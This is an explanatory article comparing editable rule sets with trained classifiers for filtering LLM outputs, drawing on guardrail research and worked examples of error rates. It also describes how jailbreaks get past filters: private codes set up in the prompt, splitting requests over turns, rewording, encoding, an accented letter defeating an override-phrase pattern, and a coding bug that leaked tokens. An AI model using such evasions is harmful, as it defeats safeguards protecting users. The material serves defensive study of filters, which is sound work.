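# Editable rules or a single trained classifier for filtering AI outputs: keeping up with new attacks

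## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter checks what an AI model has written and can block it before it reaches the user. It is separate from the model it protects (the guarded model), so its operator can change it without changing that model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "guardrail" for any algorithm that takes a model's inputs, its outputs or both and selects a response to the risks in them. A guardrail may stop a request or alter a reply until it is harmless.

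The two main ways to build a filter are to write a list of rules and to train a single model on examples of what to block. Attackers keep looking for ways past both kinds, so both need regular updates. Whether rules are easier to update, as people often say, depends partly on what counts as a successful fix, and therefore on how one counts a filter's errors.

### Where the filter looks

The simplest place for a filter is in front of the model, where it checks the user's prompt. It can reject a bad request before the model runs. But it checks only the prompt, and an innocent-looking prompt can get a harmful answer.

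An output filter checks the text that the user would receive, and it can run while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The filter produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the reply once the score passes a set limit. The filter also depends on the surrounding code. During outside testing of an early version, one tester seemed to have beaten the system completely, but the team then found a coding error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply.

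A filter that checks only the output will struggle to catch a reply whose harm depends on the prompt. If the prompt sets up a private code, the reply may look innocent when read without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that this worked against Anthropic's earlier filters, which checked prompts and outputs separately. They replaced the two checks with one exchange check, which judges the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated. Testers found 13 serious holes in the older pair over about 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange check over about 226,000. That is roughly half the rate per query, although two holes are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, but the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

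The exchange check took about 50% more compute to run. A later version greatly reduced the compute needed by screening traffic with a much lighter check first and sending only about 5.5% of it on to the heavier one. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the lighter check as a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word, instead of text.

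*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) advises operators to have filters consider the conversation's history, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns and a filter that checks only one exchange can miss it. It also recommends using filters only as one layer among several, since rewording often gets past checks on text.

### Why a model trained to refuse still gets a filter

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats safeguards inside the model as a first line of defence and external safeguards, such as filters, as a second.

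The second line of defense exists because the first fails fairly often. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it similarly, as a prompt attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Developers can train a model to resist a particular jailbreak, but they need examples of it first, and by then attackers are working on the next one.

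Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a domain and so in effect remove the safeguards. A novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer in ten is not much use to them.

The same researchers measured how much filters reduce harmful answers. On a sample of prompts from their testers, a Claude model without safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. The ordinary version, trained to refuse, did so only slightly less often, about 14% of the time. Both rates are low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the safeguards. Adding a prompt check lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output check as well lowered it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction on this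 sample came from the filters.

A separate filter can also be updated faster than the model it guards. Retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so the safety training in a deployed model often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*). A filter is much smaller to retrain, and its operator can replace it without changing the model. A company that builds on somebody else's closed model may be unable to retrain that model at all, in which case the filter is the only part it can repair.

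### Two kinds of mistake and one dial

A filter can block something harmless, which is a false positive, or let something harmful through, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. These are shares of two different groups, which may differ greatly in size.

A trained filter usually produces a score, not a yes or no. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the catch rate against the false positive rate. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along its curve, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a filter that better distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones.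 A rule that matches a text pattern has no score to adjust, but its author faces the same trade-off when deciding how broad to make the pattern.

Letting a filter block more harmless prompts can reduce missed attacks only slightly. The best detector that Piet and colleagues built missed 0.3% of jailbreaks when they let it block 0.1% of harmless prompts, and 0.2% when they let it block 1%, so ten times as many false alarms caught one more jailbreak per thousand.

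Developers tend to set a limit on false positives and then choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks within it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange check so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their prompt and output checks and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

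The team's first prototype, built without such limits and set for maximum protection, resisted thousands of hours of attack. It also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for it to be deployed. The team then wrote out many more kinds of permitted content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. The resulting filter, aimed at chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without a filter.

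Filters are much more likely to flag some kinds of harmless content than others. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a comparison of commercial and open filters, found that some of them reject benign text because it superficially resembles harmful text. A chemistry student will therefore get more false alarms than an average rate suggests, and Sharma and colleagues did see a larger increase on chemistry questions. OpenAI tells users in a help page, *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, that its automatic check will sometimes flag safe text so that it misses less harmful text.

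### Attack success rate

Researchers who test defences usually report another number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. This rate describes the whole system, because an attack succeeds only if the guarded model complies and the filter then misses the result. A low rate may therefore be due as much to the model as to the filter.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately, and that many published comparisons fail on one count or the other. The rate depends partly on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one family of attacks on three models and scored the results in several ways.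 The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. The researchers looked at 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

The choice of attacks has a similar effect. In the test above, Claude's refusal training let about 14% of attempts through. In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues tested a newer version of that model on different prompts, all of which had worked on a model without safeguards, and 86% got through.

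A filter's miss rate per attempt is little guide to the risk from a persistent attacker unless the number of attempts is also known. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. By the same formula, an attacker facing a filter that misses 5% of harmful replies has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that has blocked a text once will probably block a near copy, and the operator may ban the account before any attempt succeeds.

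### A million exchanges

None of these rates reflects how rare harmful exchanges are. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

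Of about 1,095 flags, 95 are right, or about 9%. The other 91% affect people who had done nothing wrong. In general, if h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is hc / (hc + (1 − h)f). When h is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are wrong even if the filter catches nearly every harmful exchange.

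The 0.1% figure is a reasonable assumption. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a million exchanges would still produce 500 flags.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here because a filter that never blocks anything scores higher than the filter in the example. It makes 100 mistakes in a million decisions and is 99.99% accurate, while the filter in the example makes about 1,005 and is 99.9% accurate.

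The rarity of harmful exchanges also makes misses hard to count. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work on content safety at Pinterest, note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that violations are often rare and human labelling is costly. In the example, a reviewer who read 10,000 random exchanges would expect to find one that was harmful, and would learn almost nothing about the false negative rate. Developers therefore mostly estimate misses from collections of known attacks, which has the same problems as attack success rates.

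Now suppose the operator studies the five missed exchanges and repairs the filter so that it catches four of them. The repair is a little too broad and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The filter now makes 99 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are right. The repair has stopped four more harmful replies and blocked about a thousand more harmless exchanges, but the operator will miss the added false alarms if they test it only on the attacks that prompted it. The repair may be worthwhile if the four replies were instructions for a weapon, but probably not if they were rude jokes. The operator therefore has to judge any repair, whether a new line in a rule list or a retrained model, by its false alarms as well as by the attacks it stops.

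### The two designs

A declarative rule set is a written list of what is forbidden or allowed. The list is separate from the program that enforces it, so someone can edit each rule on its own. A monolithic classifier is a single trained model whose shared parameters encode the whole boundary between blocked and allowed content.

Suppose an online shop's chat assistant must not reveal customer data. With a rule set, the shop writes rules such as "no reply may contain a customer's home address" and "discuss an order only with the person who placed it". It can turn these rules into code, have a language model read them before judging each reply, or use them to generate training examples. With a classifier, the shop collects several thousand replies, has its staff mark the ones that revealed customer data, and trains a model to score every new reply. That model contains no readable rule about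 home addresses. Customers may later find a new way to get the assistant to reveal an address (an attack change), or the shop may decide that order numbers are confidential too (a policy change). The owner of a rule set will then start by looking for a rule to edit, while the owner of a classifier will start by looking for new examples.

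## Rules that run as code

A declarative rule states what to block or allow, but not how to check for it. Rego is the declarative rule language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool that checks whether software systems comply with policies. *Policy Language*, part of the tool's documentation, explains that rule writers specify what a query should return, not how the program should work it out.

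Suppose a bank wants to keep certain words out of its chat assistant's replies. If it lists the words in a file, and a general program searches each reply for them, the list is declarative. An employee can add a word without opening the program. If a programmer instead writes an if-statement for each word, the filter blocks the same replies but isn't declarative, because changing the list means changing the program. A policy document on the bank's intranet also states what is forbidden separately from any method of checking, but it isn't part of a filter unless a program enforces it.

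Declarative rules need not be simple or in plain language. In Rego, a rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but if several rules share a name, only one of them has to apply. Big Bang's *Rego*, a guide from a US military software platform, warns of a steep learning curve. Deterministic rules always give the same result for the same input, but declarative rules may not. A chain of if-statements is deterministic without being declarative. A policy in ordinary English that a language model reads is declarative, but the model may judge the same reply differently each time.

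Code-run rules are rules that a program applies exactly as written. They range from single text patterns to small logical systems, and many depend on a trained model at some step.

### Text patterns

The simplest useful rule is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding filters to AI applications, supports such rules. One sample pattern in NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* matches payment card numbers written as four groups of four digits, with an optional space or hyphen between groups. The operator lists the patterns in a configuration file, with separate lists for users' messages, the model's replies and any documents the system retrieves. The program checks each text against every pattern on the corresponding list. If a reply matches, the user gets a standard refusal and the program records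 which pattern matched.

A pattern matches exactly what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. The card pattern misses American Express cards, which have 15 digits, and it matches 16-digit numbers that aren't card numbers, such as a payment reference. NVIDIA points out that a pattern for the whole word "password" does not match "passwords".

In September 2026, the software company Red Hat demonstrated how quickly this becomes a problem. It started with one pattern, which matched a well-known phrase telling an assistant to disregard its instructions. Replacing one letter with an accented one got past it. Red Hat then tried 35 broader patterns, which caught the obvious attacks but missed all four rephrased ones. They also blocked four harmless messages. One came from a user who wanted to "enter recovery mode" on a laptop, which matched a pattern covering any request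 to enter some mode. The demonstrator picked the messages to make a point, so the results don't provide error rates, but they show that broadening a set of patterns can add false alarms and still leave gaps.

### Similarity to stored examples

A rule can also compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The rule consists of a stored example, a threshold and an action, for instance "block any reply whose similarity to this one is at least 0.90".

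Anyone can add or delete an example, so the rule is as easy to edit as a pattern. It can also catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the example. But the embedding model determines which texts count as similar, and the rule's author can't easily tell why one paraphrase scores 0.91 and another 0.88. The author can only change the threshold or add more examples.

### Dialogue rules in NeMo Guardrails

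Some rules concern the course of a conversation. For example, a bank may want its assistant to decline every political question, however the customer words it. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that handles this with "flows", which developers write in a special language called Colang. A flow might state that when the user asks about politics, the bot answers that it cannot help.

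The toolkit applies a flow in three steps:

1. It retrieves the stored example messages closest to what the user wrote and shows them to a language model, which produces a "canonical form", a short standard paraphrase such as "ask about politics".
2. If that form matches a flow, the program takes the next step from the flow. If it matches none, the language model proposes a next step itself.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

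Only the middle step runs as code, and it runs only when a flow matches. If the model paraphrases a political question as small talk, the politics rule never fires, even if it is well written. Rebedea and colleagues tested the mechanism on 231 banking questions covering 77 kinds of request and found that it needed at least three stored examples of each kind to work well. Some models varied their paraphrases so much that the researchers recommend accepting similar forms as well as identical ones. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* also lists an option to skip the language model in the first step and rely on similarity alone.

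Flows can also call other checks. A typical flow checks the user's message and, if the message fails, removes the reply and tells the user why. This flow contains an if-statement, so it is a small program. Colang is declarative mainly in that its flows are separate from the engine that runs them.

The toolkit's own moderation checks send the text to a language model and act on its yes-or-no answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and both the prompt and output checks on, the system blocked about 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, it blocked 93% of harmful requests. The developers still advise against using the toolkit as the only safeguard, especially for safety.

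Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives a simpler configuration that uses only text patterns and a personal data detector, with no language models.

### Rules that combine detectors

Another approach is to train a small detector for each kind of harm and write logical rules to connect them. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe" and "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight that sets how strongly it counts.

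The calculation covers every combination of true and false labels. For each one, it multiplies the probabilities that the detectors assign to those labels, then multiplies the result by e raised to the total weight of the rules that the combination satisfies. This gives the combination's score. The probability that a text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which the "unsafe" label is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

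For example, one detector might give a text a 0.8 probability of containing self-harm content, while a general detector gives it only a 0.4 probability of being "unsafe". The only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has weight 2, and e² is about 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the detectors | Rule satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
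| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The "unsafe" rows add up to 2.95 out of 4.32, so the probability that the text is unsafe rises from 0.40 to about 0.68. It rises because the text likely contains self-harm content, which the rule treats as a sign that the text is unsafe.

Across six test sets, this method averaged 0.869 on a measure of how well a filter separates unsafe from safe text, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from the same detectors, with no rules, averaged 0.816. The method flagged 98.7% of prompts in a separate test of attacks, while taking the highest score flagged 74.7%. The attack test contained only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the filter would have blocked at the same setting.

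When Kang and Li extended their filter to new categories of harm in their experiment, they added a detector trained to recognise each one, although they write that the filter adapts by "simply editing the reasoning graph". The detectors are needed because a rule such as "violence implies unsafe" has no effect until a model can estimate whether a text is violent. People also have to specify the categories and the links between them, but the weights can be learned from simulated scores, without labelled examples.

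### Rules about actions

AI agents can run code or move money as well as write text, and an action is often easier to describe exactly than a sentence. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents, in which rules have three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. It checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the agent, make it reconsider or carry out a preset action.

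The rule takes only a few lines, but somebody must also write the function that determines who is family and keep its data correct. If the function uses an outdated list, the rule will run as written but give the wrong result.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules from detailed descriptions of known risks and report that these rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs. In tests with a household robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds. One rule, which allows pouring only onto items listed as allowed to get wet, covered 96 of 250 risky tasks.

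They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. One rule protected only the system files named in the examples o1 was given and missed similar ones. Another, based on a vague instruction not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results", banned pouring entirely, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Human authors can make both mistakes too.

### A filter that writes its own rules

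*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, November 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules while the system runs. The system starts with no rules. When the guarded model answers a prompt, GPT-4o judges the prompt and reply together and blocks the reply if it is harmful. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a rule based on the failure, and the system applies it to later prompts without restarting. These rules check prompts, so GPT-4o does the output filtering.

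The rule language includes text patterns and similarity rules. Each similarity rule has a stored example and a threshold, typically 0.85 or 0.90. Every rule has an action, and if several rules match, the strictest action applies. From most to least strict, the actions are block, rewrite, flag, and allow.

After a request about teaching children to use firearms, the system wrote a pattern that matches "teach", "instruct" or "show", followed closely by "children" or "kids" and then by "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". The pattern covers many rewordings of the request, but it also matches "How do I teach my children about gun safety?"

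Slater tested the system on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, using it to guard a model with no safety training. Over five runs, the attack success rate averaged 0.27%, and each run produced about 240 rules. The low rate is mostly due to the GPT-4o judge, and Slater acknowledges that the rate would have stayed low without any rules. The rules mainly save time and money. They blocked an average of 278 of the 520 requests in about 11 to 15 milliseconds each, while the judge takes around a second and needs a call to an outside service.

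A better test of the rules uses requests they were not written for. Slater let the system learn from half of the collection, froze its 159 rules and tried them on the other half. They blocked 178 of 260 requests (68.5%) and 2.3% of harmless requests. Both halves consist of direct, single-message requests, so this measures only how well the rules carry over to new topics and wordings. Slater did not test them on other methods of attack, such as encoded requests or attacks spread over several messages.

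When each kind of rule was used alone, text patterns blocked 279 harmful requests but also 5% of harmless ones, while similarity rules blocked only 36 harmful requests and no harmless ones. Slater concludes that a system needs both kinds, citing a request that got past the similarity rules and that a text pattern would probably have caught. One request is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the results show a clear trade-off between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones.

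### Four rules for a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank starts with three output rules and has its program check them in this order:

| Order | If the reply contains | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than one card number | block it |
| 2 | the word "confidential" | block it |
| 3 | one card number | hide all but the last four digits |

The first rule is there because a reply with several card numbers suggests that the assistant is reading out customer records. It has to run before the third, which hides the digits. Otherwise there would be no card numbers left to count, and a reply listing fifty customers' cards would go out with only the digits masked. The order of statements doesn't matter in Rego, but order does matter once some rules alter the text. NVIDIA warns of a similar problem when several checks run at once and one of them changes the user's message.

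Then attackers find that the assistant will write a card number in words, which none of the rules match. The bank adds a fourth rule that blocks any reply with eight or more number words in a row. It chooses eight instead of sixteen because an attacker could ask for half the number at a time. The program checks the new rule after the second one and before the masking rule. Checking it first would block the same replies and could change only the recorded reason.

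The next day, a customer who uses a screen reader asks for the helpline number in words. The assistant's reply contains eleven number words in a row, so the filter blocks it. The bank could raise the limit to sixteen, but that would also let half a card number through. Or it could add an exception for its own phone numbers, which would fix this case but give staff another list to keep up to date.

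The older rules have the same weakness. The second rule blocks "We keep your details confidential", which is an ordinary thing for a bank to write.

### What this form offers and where it fails

The bank could add its fourth rule within minutes of learning about the attack, without collecting examples or training a model. When the customer complains about the missing helpline number, staff can look up which rule blocked it and see why. A text pattern also gives the same result on the same text every time, so the bank can run the old and new rules on a month of past replies and list every reply where the results differ.

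These benefits weaken as trained models supply more of a rule's conditions. A dialogue flow applies exact rules only after a language model has paraphrased the message. In Kang and Li's system, staff can name the logical rules involved in a block, but the block may depend on a detector's score of 0.8 that nobody can explain.

Text patterns fail when the same content takes another form. An assistant that writes "for internal eyes only" gets past the rule on "confidential", as does one that replies in German and writes "vertraulich". Encoding is a more deliberate version of the same problem and can change every character while keeping the content intact. The bank can write a rule for each variant it knows about, and a similarity rule may cover some of the rest, but an attacker needs only one variant that these rules miss.

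The same words can be acceptable in one context and harmful in another. "Your balance is £2,310" is fine if the account holder asked and a serious leak if somebody else did. No text pattern can distinguish these cases, but a rule that also receives the account number and the logged-in customer's identity can do so exactly, much as an AgentSpec rule checks the recipient of a transfer. This works only for facts that the bank's systems record. If the bank also forbids personal investment advice, "Many people your age hold more shares" may be advice or a general remark, depending on what the customer asked, and no database field records which it is.

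## Written policies that a language model reads and applies

A language model can often settle cases that text patterns and database fields can't. A bank that forbids personal investment advice can give a model the rule in plain English together with each conversation. The model then judges whether a reply such as "Many people your age hold more shares" amounts to advice for this customer. To change the rule, the bank edits the text, and the new wording applies from the next reply.

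However, the model has to interpret the policy's text, while a program executes a coded rule. The bank can edit the policy in a minute and still not know which verdicts that changed.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models built to apply written policies, which anyone can download and modify. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message or a whole chat, and writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, adds that developers can set how much the model reasons, and that the raw reasoning is meant for them, not ordinary users.

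The models are open versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The task was to label content under a policy, and the reward came from matching the correct judgments of human experts. This method still needs expert labels, but it uses them to teach the model how to apply policies in general, so a new policy doesn't need its own set.

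OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it gives no figures. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, also has a trained safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Test results and costs

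OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the content correctly under every one. The second applied OpenAI's internal policies to a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. The third applied a short handwritten policy to ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot.

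The last two tests use F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of harmful items caught) as 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | Several policies, all correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
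| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (without the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training helped much more with several policies than with one, adding 11 to 14 points in the first column and about 3 to 4 in the others. The scores in the first column understate the accuracy on each policy, because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right less than half the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

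A separate run gave a similar result on the moderation set. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt oss safeguard* lists an F1 of 0.825.

OpenAI names two limits of this approach. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. Safety reasoning can also take a lot of compute, and in some launches it has used as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI reduces this by using small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner checks. It also sometimes runs the check in the background to avoid delaying the user, so the user may see part of a bad reply before the system blocks it.

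None of the three tests involved editing a policy and checking whether the verdicts changed accordingly, although easy editing is the main attraction of the design.

### Three other designs

A policy-reading filter can be much smaller. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from an open model with 7 billion parameters and trains it on about 10,000 public examples. The model reads a list of 18 categories of harm, with instructions to reason before it answers. During training, which needs no labels for the reasoning itself, the model makes several attempts at each example. Each attempt earns a reward of α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy, where format and accuracy are each 0 or 1, and the training favours attempts that score above the average for that example.

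Users adapt RSafe by replacing its list of categories. On WildGuardTest, a collection of prompts not used in training, replacing the standard list with the test's own categories was enough to raise F1 from 0.772 to 0.823. This gain is close to a best case because the new list matched the scheme used to label the test. Zheng and colleagues point out that users who can't name the harms they worry about won't get the full benefit.

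*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) splits policy documents into passages and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the reply under review. One model writes arguments that the reply breaks the policy, and another writes arguments that it doesn't. After two rounds of debate, a judge model scores the reply from 1 to 3 on each of two measures, breach of policy and practical danger. A fixed rule adds the scores and labels the reply safe if the total is 3 or less, borderline if it is 4, and unsafe if it is 5 or 6.

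Across eight test sets, the best version of the debate averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 86% for WildGuard, a conventional trained classifier, and 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The debate needs at least five model responses for every check.

To show that the system could change tasks, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while the ordinary gpt-oss-20b managed 86%. The swap clearly worked, but the result is weak evidence that the system follows a policy's exact wording, because language models have already learned a good deal about Wikipedia vandalism and the system beat gpt-oss-20b by only four edits. A policy that contradicts the judgments the model would otherwise make would be a harder test.

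In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on policies that contradict each other. They wrote policies ranging from very permissive to very strict and labelled the same content under each. Some versions differed only in a small detail, such as whether a hate speech policy protected a particular group. Since a post's label depends on the policy, the model can't learn from these examples that the post is simply bad. The model has 9 billion parameters and answers with a single token in under 200 milliseconds. On held-out content and policies, its F1 was 91% for hate speech (GPT-4o scored 87%) but only 73% for harassment.

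The method needs very clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues required independent readers' labels to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, and they avoided rules about whether a claim is true or what its author intended. "No personal investment advice" would probably not meet that standard until the bank defined "advice".

### When one clause changes

Suppose the bank's policy says "Block any reply that recommends an investment". The bank then launches a savings bond and adds "except our own savings bond". The table shows the correct verdicts before and after the edit.

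| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "You should put your savings into our bond." | Block | Allow |
| "You should put your savings into gold." | Block | Block |
| "Our bond pays 3% a year." | Allow | Allow |
| "Sell your shares and buy gold, then our bond." | Block | Block |

Only the first verdict should change. The model may keep blocking that reply because it has learned elsewhere that chatbots shouldn't recommend investments. It may also start allowing the fourth reply because that reply mentions the exempt product. The bank can check for both errors by running the old and new policies on past replies, as it would with text patterns. It should also run the old policy twice, since some verdicts may change even when the policy doesn't.

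*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for the first kind of error. The test used content that broke a rule, then deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply users' own policies, did so in 36%.

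The policy did affect the models' output, since they called nearly everything safe when Li and colleagues removed all the rules. It seems that the presence of any rules made the models more likely to flag content, and that they then judged harm partly by what they had learned in training. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, an operator who deleted a rule from DynaGuard's policy would have found that it kept blocking most of the content it had blocked under that rule.

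Li and colleagues also built their own guard, which replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal vectors and must name the rules that the content breaks. Its speed is more impressive than its handling of edited rules. It took about 0.75 seconds per check, against 8.4 for the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in text, but on a test with shuffled and deleted rules it scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

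Larger models have trouble with changed policies too, at least for images. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired 265 images with different policies, so that nearly every image was forbidden under some and allowed under others. A medical photograph, for example, may be fine on a teaching site and unacceptable on a family one. To determine the correct answers, they had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and then applied each policy to those facts as a rule run in code.

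The main score gives credit only when a model handles the change of verdict correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, and Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety classifier, scored 1.6. Some of these errors may come from misreading the image rather than the policy, although people judged about 89% of the individual cases correctly.

Song and colleagues raised the score to 72.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs. Each pair shows the same image under a policy that blocks it (q⁺) and one that allows it (q⁻). If s is the model's score for "unsafe", the training adds a penalty of

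max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]),

which disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin m. The benefit carried over only partly to new policies. On policies of the kind used in training, the model's accuracy was 86.3%, but on unfamiliar ones it fell to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%. It still did better than Gemini on the paired score for those policies, 70.4 to 55.9.

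Verdicts should also change when the content changes and the policy stays the same. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests this with 128 images and minimally edited safe copies, in which a weapon might become a camera.

### Long policies and exceptions

Real policies have many clauses, and some change how others apply. The bank might forbid investment recommendations in one clause, permit them in another if the customer has completed a risk questionnaire, and require a warning in a third if the reply mentions past returns. The model has to check the exception before it applies the ban.

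*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models apply such policies. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The first level has about 16 separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has a similar structure, with about 33 rules that use invented concepts so that models can't rely on what they already know. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and experts who checked a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels.

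The table shows how often a model named exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

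Filtering is easier than this, because the conversations broke about six rules each and a filter only has to detect one violation to block the reply. These numbers are therefore not error rates for blocking. They matter more for editing the policy, because a model that blocks a reply under the wrong clause may keep blocking it after the operator removes the clause that actually applied.

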